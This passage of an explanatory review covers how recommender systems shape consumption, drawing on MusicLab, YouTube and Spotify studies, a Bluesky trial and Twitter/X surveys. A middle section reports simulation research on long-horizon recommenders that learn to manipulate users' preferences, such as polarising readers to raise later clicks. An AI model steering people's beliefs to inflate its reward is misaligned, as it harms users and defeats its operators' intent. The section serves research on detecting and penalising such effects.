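Under the second version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side. Their clicks on centrist articles fell by 15–20%. Centrist participants' choices did not change significantly.

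An earlier test with 432 people and randomly ordered articles helps explain why. Participants with strong views said they would like or share about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for everyone else. A ranking that rewards likes therefore gives people with strong views more influence over what moderates on their side see first. Position also affected clicks. Each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to be clicked, so the top article in a list of ten was about 2.2 times (1.09^9) as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, later found a similar effect with 204 new participants: the top article got 17.8% of clicks and the bottom one 7.8%. Visible like counts, which the researchers had assigned at random, had a larger effect, with 21% of clicks going to articles with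 the highest counts and 7.2% to those with the lowest.

The experiment with live rankings introduced separate rankings and rewarded likes at the same time, so it cannot show how much each change contributed to the effect. In the accompanying simulations, separate rankings mattered more. The experiment also had only three independent rankings for each topic and version, too few for a statistical test that treats each ranking as one observation. Participants had to click on something, every topic was contentious, and the experiment measured clicks rather than beliefs.

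### Eight histories of the same songs

MusicLab, the classic experiment on early luck, did not use a recommender. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes how 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one, and the researchers randomly divided these people among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts that started at zero.

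In this experiment each song had eight separate histories, whereas on an ordinary platform a hit has only one, and nobody can tell how it would have done with a different start. The songs were the same in every world and listeners were assigned to worlds at random, so large differences between the worlds had to come from people following one another. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded, but the rest could reach almost any level of success. These results resemble those of an urn model in which the items differ somewhat in appeal.

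In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the popularity ranking, so visitors saw the least popular songs as the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the overall ranking did not stay inverted.

### Sales and listening

Field experiments on diversity seem to contradict each other because they use different baselines for comparison. Lee and Hosanagar's *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* analysed a randomised experiment at a large North American retailer with 1.1 million customers and about 82,000 products. "Customers who bought this also bought" recommendations made total sales less diverse than they were without any recommendations. The effect was larger when the system learned from purchases than when it learned from page views. Individual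 customers' purchases did not always become less diverse, which makes the result an example of the diversity paradox. According to Lee's account on Carnegie Mellon University's website, recommendations helped people explore and buy more products.

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found the reverse on Spotify. Their experiment recommended podcasts to about 900,000 users in 17 countries, basing the recommendations on music listening for one group and on popularity within each user's demographic group for the other. Personalisation increased podcast streams by 29%. It reduced the diversity of the average person's podcasts by 11.5% but raised the diversity of all podcast listening by 6%.

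Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with no recommendations, while the Spotify team compared personalised recommendations with a popularity chart. The two experiments are consistent because a personalised system can spread attention more widely than a chart does but less widely than people would on their own. They also differ in product and algorithm.

Anderson and colleagues' *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020) found that people whose listening became more diverse over time tended to do so by relying less on the algorithm and more on their own searches and choices. The study was observational, so a growing appetite for variety might have caused both changes. All of these results describe systems from 2020 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

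### YouTube

The fear that YouTube gradually leads viewers towards extremism rests largely on evidence from 2019 and before. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), Ribeiro and colleagues tracked comments across several years and found that many people who commented on far-right channels had previously commented on milder ones. They also collected recommendations without logging in as any particular viewer. They found far-right channels through channel recommendations, but did not reach far-right videos through video recommendations. The study shows that commenters moved towards far-right channels, but not whether the recommender caused this. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, so the audit does not describe the later system.

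Separating the recommender's influence from the viewer's intentions requires knowing what the same person would have watched otherwise. Hosseinmardi and colleagues approximated this in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (2024). They had automated accounts (bots) watch the videos in real users' histories so that YouTube would treat the bots like those users. Some bots then kept watching what the person had actually watched, while others chose only from YouTube's recommendations according to a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan material. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations adjusted within about 30 videos, while the homepage recommendations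 took longer.

This is good evidence that, after 2019, YouTube's recommender was on average less partisan than its most partisan viewers. It does not show what would have happened if those viewers had never had a recommender, since their viewing histories already included some videos it had suggested.

Liu and colleagues tested whether video recommendations change people's political views in *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (PNAS, 2025). A filter bubble forms when a system shows people mostly material that matches their existing views. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the researchers built a site that resembled YouTube, showed real YouTube videos, and altered YouTube's own recommendations to make them politically balanced or slanted. The slanted recommendations had little or no consistent effect on participants'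 policy views. The researchers acknowledge that the exposure was brief and that small effects would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size. Other experiments have altered the rankings of working social media feeds for weeks or months.

### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

A simulation needs a rule for how users choose, and that rule can determine much of the result. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users must consume something in every round. Mansoury and colleagues' simulated users choose only by an item's rank, and Park and colleagues' accept every recommendation by default. Real people ignore most recommendations, search for things themselves and sometimes leave. When Park and colleagues included even half of that independent behaviour, the decline in recall disappeared.

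Participants in field studies choose freely, unlike simulated users, but the studies are usually too short to capture effects that build up over many rounds, and they seldom observe retraining. Liu and colleagues altered participants' recommendations, but the participants' choices did not train the next version of YouTube. Su and colleagues' three-month test at Google, which kept the training logs separate, is a rare exception, but it measured satisfaction, not homogenisation or political views.

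The studies also measure different outcomes. People can click on more extreme articles without changing their opinions, and a shop's sales can become more concentrated while each customer tries new things. The simulations provide reasonable evidence that retraining can homogenise consumption, but they can't establish how large the effect is on any real platform. The YouTube experiments are evidence against large, rapid effects on political opinion, but they provide much less evidence about slow changes in what people consume.

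### A parallel-worlds test on Bluesky

A randomised trial on Bluesky now tries to measure the feedback loop directly in a working news feed. The social network, which had about 40 million users in October 2025, lets anyone run a feed with their own ranking algorithm (*Paper Skygest*, 2026), so researchers can test a ranking there without the platform's cooperation.

Such feeds already show signs of a loop. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026), an audit of 250 of them, compared posts with identical text that were available to the same feed at the same time. In a third of 64,853 such groups, the feed returned one copy and left out another. Authors whom a feed had never shown ranked lower by 0.061 on a scale where first place scores 1, second 1/2 and third 1/3, which is roughly the gap between fifth place and seventh. The audit is observational, so new authors may differ from established ones in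 ways that it did not capture.

Gaffney and colleagues (2026), in *A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence*, registered the trial in April. It uses the Trending News feed of Graze, a company that makes tools for running feeds, and randomly assigns an expected 9,000 users to nine groups. There are three ranking rules and, as in MusicLab, several parallel worlds for each, in this case three. The existing rule ranks posts by interactions within a world. The other two rank them by interactions per showing, with light or heavy smoothing, which pulls the estimate for a little-seen post towards the average. The researchers give this formula for their own measure of quality, which they smooth in a similar way:

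smoothed rate = (interactions + 10 × average rate) ÷ (showings + 10)

In the earlier example of two equally good videos, A had two clicks in ten showings and B had none. If the average rate is 10%, the formula estimates A's click rate at 15% and B's at 5%, instead of 20% and 0%, so B is still behind but its unlucky start lowers its estimate less.

The trial will measure how unequally each rule distributes attention among good posts from the same hour, and how much the same post's exposure varies between worlds that use the same rule. The researchers judge quality by responses to the posts in a separate chronological feed, which the experimental rankings should affect less. They expect a trade-off because rules that spread attention more evenly react faster to small amounts of data, which may make each post's success depend more on luck.

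The researchers scheduled the new rankings for 23 June to 23 September 2026, and the trial formally ends in March 2027. Its registry entry listed no results as of 19 October 2026. Graze's *Better, Together* (2026) announced on 26 August, with four weeks of the test left, that the company was joining Flipboard, a news-reading app, which may complicate the trial.

The results should show how much early luck matters in a real feed and whether a different ranking rule can reduce its effect. They will be less useful for understanding the homogenisation that Chaney and colleagues found, because the registered rules count interactions and do not retrain a model of each user's tastes, and because posts drop out of the feed after 48 hours, which limits each loop to two days.

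## Do recommenders change what users want and what creators make?

Suppose a user clicked on 5% of the cycling videos in her feed in March and 20% in June. Perhaps she liked cycling all along, but the system showed her the wrong cycling videos in March. Perhaps watching cycling videos gave her a new interest. Or perhaps she cares no more about cycling than before, and clicks because she hopes the feed will then show her less politics.

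The logs look the same in all three cases. If the system misread a user's fixed taste, a statistical correction can help. If her taste changed, the company has influenced her, and she might object. If she clicked strategically, her clicks depend on how she thinks the system works, so they may not predict what she would do under another ranking rule.

In principle, researchers could separate these explanations by letting two groups use different recommenders for some months and then giving everyone the same feed, though few studies come close to this design. The groups should behave alike again if their tastes were fixed, but still differ if their tastes changed. Strategic behaviour should depend on what the researchers tell people about how the system uses their clicks.

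### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a 2022 experiment that is the closest recent test on a working platform. A Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers to go to bed. For one week, the app raised the ranking score of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, until each user had received one.

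Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the treated group, and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Luo and colleagues argue that the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and had shown them too few to correct the estimate. In their account, the reminders served as accidental exploration, and the system adjusted the feed based on users' responses. As evidence, they show that recommendations shifted towards categories that celebrity fans also watched, and that the shift lasted after the boost ended. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select, did not change.

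This explanation is plausible, but some of the details fit it poorly. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by only 0.6%, while gaming videos' share rose by 3.9%. Users also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category, which could reflect better matching or a new habit of staying up late. The two groups never returned to an identical feed, so the experiment cannot rule out a change in the users themselves. It does show that an intervention affecting about one in 400 of a day's recommendations can have effects that last for weeks and are the opposite of what its designers announced.

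### Why a long horizon rewards influence

Most ranking models predict how a user will respond to the next item. Some companies, including YouTube and Meta, have also worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise the total reward, usually engagement, over many steps.

This creates an incentive to influence users. The total depends on how a user responds next week, and this week's recommendations can affect those responses. A sequence of recommendations that makes a user easier to predict or to keep on the platform can therefore raise the total. Training reinforces whatever raises the total, so the system can learn to change users without anyone at the company intending it.

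Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The first conspiracy video earns a reward of −100 but turns him into a believer, and each later one earns 100. If showing him none earns 0, the conspiracy strategy is behind after one video, level after two and ahead from the third onwards. They also prove a more general result, which in its simplest form is that influence pays when:

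extra reward per step × number of steps that count > one-off cost of changing the user

If changing the user permanently raises the average reward at all, a long enough horizon will make the change worthwhile.

### Demonstrations in simulation

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that such an incentive can return after engineers have tried to remove it. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs, as a recommender does if it changes users' interests or drives some users away. The incentive is hidden if the training method gives the algorithm no way to learn from the benefit of the shift.

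The researchers tested this with a simple game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. They trained programs to maximise only the current round's score, so the programs should have defected every time, and with ordinary training they almost always did. The researchers then added an outer layer of selection, which trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations then often learned to cooperate, because copies that had cooperated earlier tended to have higher scores when they were compared.

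In a toy news recommender, the same outer layer made predictions more accurate and sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the copies between separate environments so that no copy benefited from the changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not in the recommender. The result matters for ordinary platforms because a company also applies an outer layer of selection when it repeatedly keeps whichever version retains the most users, even if each version predicts only the next click.

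Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define user tampering by comparing a recommender system with one trained the same way in an imaginary world where recommendations do not affect preferences. The system exploits user tampering if the two would make different recommendations in at least one situation.

In their simulation, a system recommends 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. The simulation assumes that right-wing articles make this user more likely to click on left-wing ones later, based on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation. The trained system first tested the user's views, then recommended mostly right-wing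 articles, and recommended left-wing ones in the second half. This can increase total clicks. Suppose that eight right-wing articles raise the chance of a left-wing click from 40% to 70%. Showing them instead of left-wing articles loses 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 expected clicks, but the higher chance adds 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 over the next 15 left-wing articles.

The system treated right-wing users in the mirror-image way and did not act to polarise centrists, whose preferences it could not usefully change. A cruder strategy, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then kept to the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Tampering therefore earned the platform little extra reward in this environment, but training still converged on it.

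In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose a way to detect such effects before launch. An induced preference shift is a change that the recommender causes in what users want. Their method trains a model on past logs to infer each user's preferences and how they change, then uses it to simulate the same users under a new recommender. It scores the items these simulated users choose against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. A large gap between the first score and the other two is a warning sign, and designers can train a recommender to maximise the sum of all three.

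The table gives the results for simulated users whose preferences can change.

| Preferences used to judge the chosen items | Next-step system | Long-horizon system | Long-horizon system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that had no value under their initial preferences. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

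All three studies used simulations designed so that users could be influenced. The studies show that a system can learn through training to influence people when influence is possible, but they don't show how easily real users' tastes can be changed or whether any deployed system does this.

### Predicting only the next action

A system that maximises only the next response is not rewarded for giving up a click now to get more later, so on its own it would not learn to show left-wing users a run of right-wing articles. But it is not rewarded for leaving preferences unchanged either, and the next-step system in the table moved users' preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less far. Simulations of repeated retraining also show homogenisation without long-term planning.

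Some kinds of influence also increase engagement immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust later recommendations less, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will keep recommending it, while a system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, according to the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues. Engineers therefore can't remove every harmful incentive just by shortening or lengthening the horizon.

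### Which preferences count as unmanipulated?

To penalise an induced shift, someone has to choose which preferences the system should have left in place. If they choose the user's initial preferences, the system is penalised when someone learns to enjoy jazz or loses interest in gambling. The 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues therefore adds a second baseline, called natural preference shifts. Ideally, this would be how someone's tastes would develop if they could see and consider everything available. Since nobody can, the researchers substitute random recommendations. But a random feed also influences people, because it reflects whatever creators upload. In the simulation, the random feed also moved users away from their initial preferences, in the opposite direction from the long-horizon system.

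The 2024 paper compares eight possible objectives and finds a serious flaw in each. If the system maximises satisfaction at each moment, it converts Bob. If it serves his initial preferences and he starts as a believer, it keeps him one and brings him back if he changes his mind. Judging by his final preferences gives the system even more freedom to change him. A stricter rule allows only policies that every possible version of Bob would consider at least as good as having no system. This rule is safe, but the versions may disagree so much that the system can do nothing.

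Mathematics cannot determine which version of Bob should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a change that seems desirable, such as a student coming to value a course that bored them at first. Most people would want the system to encourage the student but leave Bob alone. Penalising preference shifts is therefore a correction to the system's objective.

### Users who try to steer the system

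In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for strategic behaviour by changing what people believed about a recommender while keeping the way it chose songs the same. They recruited 750 people to use a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so differences between groups could not be due to some groups getting songs better suited to their tastes.

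Before the second of two five-minute sessions, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, and the second 6.4. The second group's instructions did not mention the like and dislike buttons, yet this group also used them less than people who had received no information. This suggests that people normally assume that likes matter and act accordingly.

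The researchers had also told half the participants at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people liked or disliked 3.6 more songs on average, skipped more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each one. They seem to have sacrificed some listening pleasure to give the system more information.

Cen and colleagues did not find that the information about likes mattered more to participants who expected to receive recommendations, which is hard to explain if people use the buttons to improve their recommendations. Some participants may simply have done what they thought the instructions required. In a survey afterwards, though, nearly half said they tried to steer recommendations on the platforms they use. Some ignored songs or videos they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones, used private browsing, or kept separate accounts for different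 moods. Users may also engage with an item to get it recommended to other people. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies this mainly in theory, and its survey of 100 Americans is too small to show how common it is.

This behaviour complicates the choice of weights. A platform may give likes a high weight because they have been a good sign of what people value. Once users learn about the weight, they may start to like posts for other reasons, and the old data no longer show what a like means.

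### Creators respond to the ranking too

Creators have a stronger reason to adapt because their audience and income depend on exposure. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) recounts that after Facebook changed its feed in 2018, the head of BuzzFeed warned that the change was boosting junk and divisive content, and negative political messaging increased in Poland. These reports suggest that creators adapt to ranking, but they don't separate its effect from everything else that changed.

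Most of the other work is theoretical. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can attract engagement by improving their content or by using tricks such as misleading headlines. Ranking by engagement maximises engagement if the supply of content is fixed. Once creators adapt, it can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because it also rewards the tricks.

Better matching doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a system that shows viewers only their preferred category, regardless of quality. Creators in this model have no reason to make an effort, so quality collapses. In the model of *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024), the strength of exploration also affects how much creators produce, and the platform has to balance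 that production against users' short-term satisfaction.

Cheap video production can make the problem worse. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a platform that tests each new video on a few viewers, so producers design the cover and first three seconds to pass the test. In the paper's toy model, if the supply of new videos triples and all the added ones just pass, good videos make up about 7% of the top pool. This figure depends on the model's assumptions and is not an estimate for any real platform.

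### Why small experiments miss changes in supply

Suppose a company tests a ranking rule that doubles the views of long videos, but applies it to only 1% of users. If a creator's long videos used to get 100 views, they now get 99 + 2 = 101. Hardly anyone will start making longer videos for a 1% gain, though many might if the company launched the rule for everyone and their views doubled. If some creators adapt during the test, their new videos reach users both with and without the rule, so comparing the two groups still misses much of the effect. Creators also need time to notice a change and respond, and *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) lists this delay among the reasons small tests can mislead.

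Assigning creators instead of users to groups creates a different problem, because creators compete for the same slots. If two equal groups share 100 showings and the company boosts one group's scores, that group might get 60 and the other 40. Comparing the groups suggests that the boost raises exposure by half, but if everyone received it, each group would get 50. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) studies this problem on a platform where creators pay for exposure, and finds that the simple comparison would have led the company to launch the worse algorithm.

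Experiments on creators therefore need special designs. Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Shaping*, used one at LinkedIn to test a system that accounts for how much creators value feedback from their audience. They report that the system benefited hundreds of thousands of creators without making the feed worse for readers. To learn whether a ranking rule changes what people make, a company could again assign whole countries to the rule, so that it applies to most of the audience for creators there, and run the test long enough for them to adapt.

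## Does engagement show what users want?

Someone can choose every video freely and still wish, at one in the morning, that they had stopped at midnight. A platform that ranks by engagement treats that extra hour of viewing as a sign that they wanted it.

Economists have traditionally inferred what people want from what they choose, even when people later say they regret the choice. Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference in 1938, and ranking by engagement applies it to billions of very small choices.

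### The case for trusting behaviour

Engagement is harder to fake than survey answers because it takes time. A person who spends twenty minutes on cooking videos gives up whatever else they could have done, while saying in a survey that one would like more documentaries takes almost no effort. People can press a few buttons to steer a music player, as in Cen and colleagues' experiment, but few will sit through hours of video they dislike just to give a model false data. Engagement data are also far more plentiful than survey answers.

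There is also a moral argument for respecting users' choices. A company that overrules them has to rely on somebody else's judgement of what is good for users, and a product manager has no obvious claim to know better than a nurse who unwinds with celebrity gossip after a night shift. Longer-term behaviour also seems to favour engagement-based feeds. Users whom platforms moved to a roughly chronological feed came back less often for months or years, which a few impulsive clicks can't explain.

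A choice shows what someone wants only if they know roughly what they are choosing, which a misleading headline prevents. The item they would prefer must also be among the few on offer, and they must want, on reflection, what they choose in the moment.

### When impulse and judgement disagree

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models users whose choices in the moment conflict with their considered wishes. It uses psychology's distinction between a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. The user repeatedly decides whether to view one more item. If the item tempts System 1, the user views it, whatever System 2 would have decided. Otherwise System 2 decides, and the user continues only if the content is worth more than the other things they could do with the time. The model measures the user's welfare by System 2's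 values, but the platform sees only how long the user stays.

In this model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. It can still make them worse off because it has to infer their happiness from their engagement. Changing a company's business model would therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose a platform can fill a session with junk items (type J) or worthwhile ones (type W). After each item, the user continues with a fixed probability, so:

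expected items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − probability of continuing)

net value of a session = items viewed × (value of an item − cost of the time it takes)

| | Type J | Type W |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each item, on reflection | 1 | 3 |
| Cost of the time it takes | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of continuing | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected items viewed | 10 | 2 |
| Net value of the session | −10 | +2 |

An A/B test would show that J produces five times as much engagement as W, and the session data would give no sign of a problem. But users continue with J only because each item makes the next one tempting, when System 2 would have stopped before the first. With W, users stop when they have seen what they came for. Such a session can be both short and good, as when someone looks up how to mend a puncture and then goes off to mend it.

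In this model, more engagement can help or hurt the user. If engineers improve W so that the probability of continuing rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the user views 2.5 items and gains 2.5. If they make J more tempting so that the probability of continuing rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the user views 20 items and loses 20. Both changes would pass an engagement test. Kleinberg and colleagues show more generally that the effect of higher engagement on users depends on which features of the content change to produce it.

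Users can also decide in a calm moment whether to keep the app at all, which gives a platform some reason to care about value. Suppose the user in the example knows what share of her sessions are type J. If that share is s, her average net value per session is:

2 × (1 − s) − 10 × s = 2 − 12s

She should delete the app if more than one session in six is type J. A platform that wanted as much viewing as possible without losing her could keep the share just below that. Her average session would then rise from 2 items to about 3.3, while her benefit would fall from 2 to almost nothing. Aiming for retention would protect her from a feed of pure junk, but she could still lose nearly everything that made the app worth having. (This assumes that she can delete the app once she decides to.)

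The model rests on the debatable assumption that System 2 is right about what an item is worth. People can feel guilty about harmless pleasures, and the nurse might tell a researcher that celebrity gossip is a waste of time simply because she has heard other people say so. The model shows what follows if impulse and judgement conflict, but experiments are needed to find out how often they do.

### Evidence on self-control

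In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants to spend less time on social media and similar apps for three weeks. These participants still used the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. Others got an optional tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, and their use fell by 16%, or about 22 minutes a day.

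People who already spent as much time on their phones as they wanted would have little reason to restrict themselves. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and self-control problems don't explain the other two-thirds of use. The experiment also measured time spent on apps, not which posts people saw, and a person can spend too long on an app even if it chooses posts perfectly.

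*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations that match what people actually want with recommendations that match what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But they felt the second kind was a better use of their time, and it made them more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

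The result about enjoyment complicates the view that people get little from consuming type J. Readers may enjoy a sensational opinion piece and still think their time was badly spent. People who intend to return to a service also don't always do so, and a defender of revealed preferences could reply that these readers would soon have gone back to the sensational articles.

### Using an app while wishing it did not exist

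People may also use a service because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They first measured how much students would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the usual economic measure, students valued both apps highly.

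The researchers then asked about a deactivation that would also cover other students at the university. This time the average TikTok user would pay $28 for this, and the average Instagram user would pay $10. Many students evidently used the apps partly because being the only one without them would be unpleasant.

Each student may be right to stay on TikTok as long as their friends do, and would make the same choice after a week's reflection, so this doesn't require any weakness of will. But platforms record engagement when users' friends are already on the app, so even perfect engagement data could not show whether users would choose a world in which their friends were on it. The evidence comes from students and concerns two apps as whole services, so it offers little guidance on how either app should rank its posts.

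Participants in both of these economic experiments made choices with real consequences, either setting limits that would later restrict them or naming prices that could determine what happened to their accounts. The case against engagement therefore doesn't depend on trusting what people say over what they do. People may act differently when offered a choice that a feed doesn't give them, such as a limit on tomorrow's use.

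### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Earlier research had found that emotional and hostile posts draw more engagement, but this could reflect users' own decisions about whom to follow. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of ranking from the effect of those decisions by comparing each user's engagement-ranked timeline with the latest tweets from accounts the same user followed.

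The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, hiding them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets shuffled together and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

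The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much the chronological tweets varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
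| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Anger appeared in 62% of the political tweets that the algorithm selected, compared with 52% of those in the chronological timeline. Engagement ranking made readers feel more of every emotion in the survey. The researchers had predicted that it would make readers happier and less angry, since platforms test their algorithms for how well they retain users.

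Twitter's tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Yet users said they wanted the tweets it selected only very slightly more than the latest tweets from accounts they followed, and they wanted its selection of political tweets less. Engagement does carry some information about what people say they want, but in this study it was a poor guide, especially for political tweets.

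Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweets' emotions and politics, and its judgements led to similar conclusions. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Participants may also have tired of answering the same questions about twenty tweets. The study covered only one point in time, so it can't show whether the effects on readers' feelings last.

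### Posts that conflict with users' values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked users of the same platform, by then called X, about their general values instead of individual posts. In September and October 2024, they studied 715 American users, who reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The researchers used a language model trained on human judgements to identify the values expressed in posts, then tested which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the algorithmic For You feed.

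The researchers measured agreement by correlating each person's ranking of the 19 values with the ranking of those values in the posts. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.30 for all posts from accounts people followed, so users tended to follow accounts that shared their values. For the values the algorithm amplified, the average was −0.15. The algorithm favoured posts about following rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and concern for others.

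The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans. The finding that X amplifies values its users reject is therefore well supported only for Democrats. Users of both parties thought the algorithm matched their values more closely than it actually did.

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in how people engaged with posts. The next table gives the correlation between users' values and the posts they engaged with over 24 hours.

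| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that agreed with their values, but agreement had little effect on whether they replied. Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but the code Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers suggest a feedback loop in which people reply to posts that offend them, and the system learns to predict those replies and then shows people more such posts.

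This is plausible but not yet well tested. The researchers had only 961 likes, reposts and replies to analyse, from 149 people, which would mean about 65 replies in all. The study was observational, and nobody changed the weight on replies to see whether the mismatch shrank. (X has since changed how it scores replies, its former head of product said, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).)

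Engagement as a whole isn't necessarily misleading, because more than nine in ten actions in the study were likes or reposts, and those tended to match users' values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university summary of the study, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the data on individual behaviour don't support this. In the terms of the earlier theory of weights, likes and reposts seem more value-faithful than replies, so a company that counts them all as engagement could reduce the problem by changing its weights.

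General values are also an uncertain guide to what someone wants to read. A person who cares about the natural world may open X for football news. A low correlation would then show only that they use the app for something else. The negative correlations are harder to explain this way, though a user might have good reason to want to see what their opponents say.

### Would people choose a narrower feed?

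If a platform ranked by stated preferences instead, users might ask for posts that flatter their own side. To explore this, Milli and colleagues scored each tweet they had already collected as 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not. They then put the ten highest-scoring tweets in a new timeline, breaking ties at random.

This timeline had less anger, partisanship and political hostility than the engagement-ranked one. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the political side opposed to the reader's. The timeline showed fewer tweets attacking the reader's own side, but about as many attacking the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the timelines.

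The stated-preference timeline was more pleasant, but possibly more one-sided. Under the engagement algorithm, 16% of political tweets came from the other side, compared with 11% in the chronological timeline. The algorithm may have picked many of those extra tweets because they were provocative. The stated-preference timeline also drew on only about twenty tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Users might welcome civil posts from the other side if the pool contained more of them.

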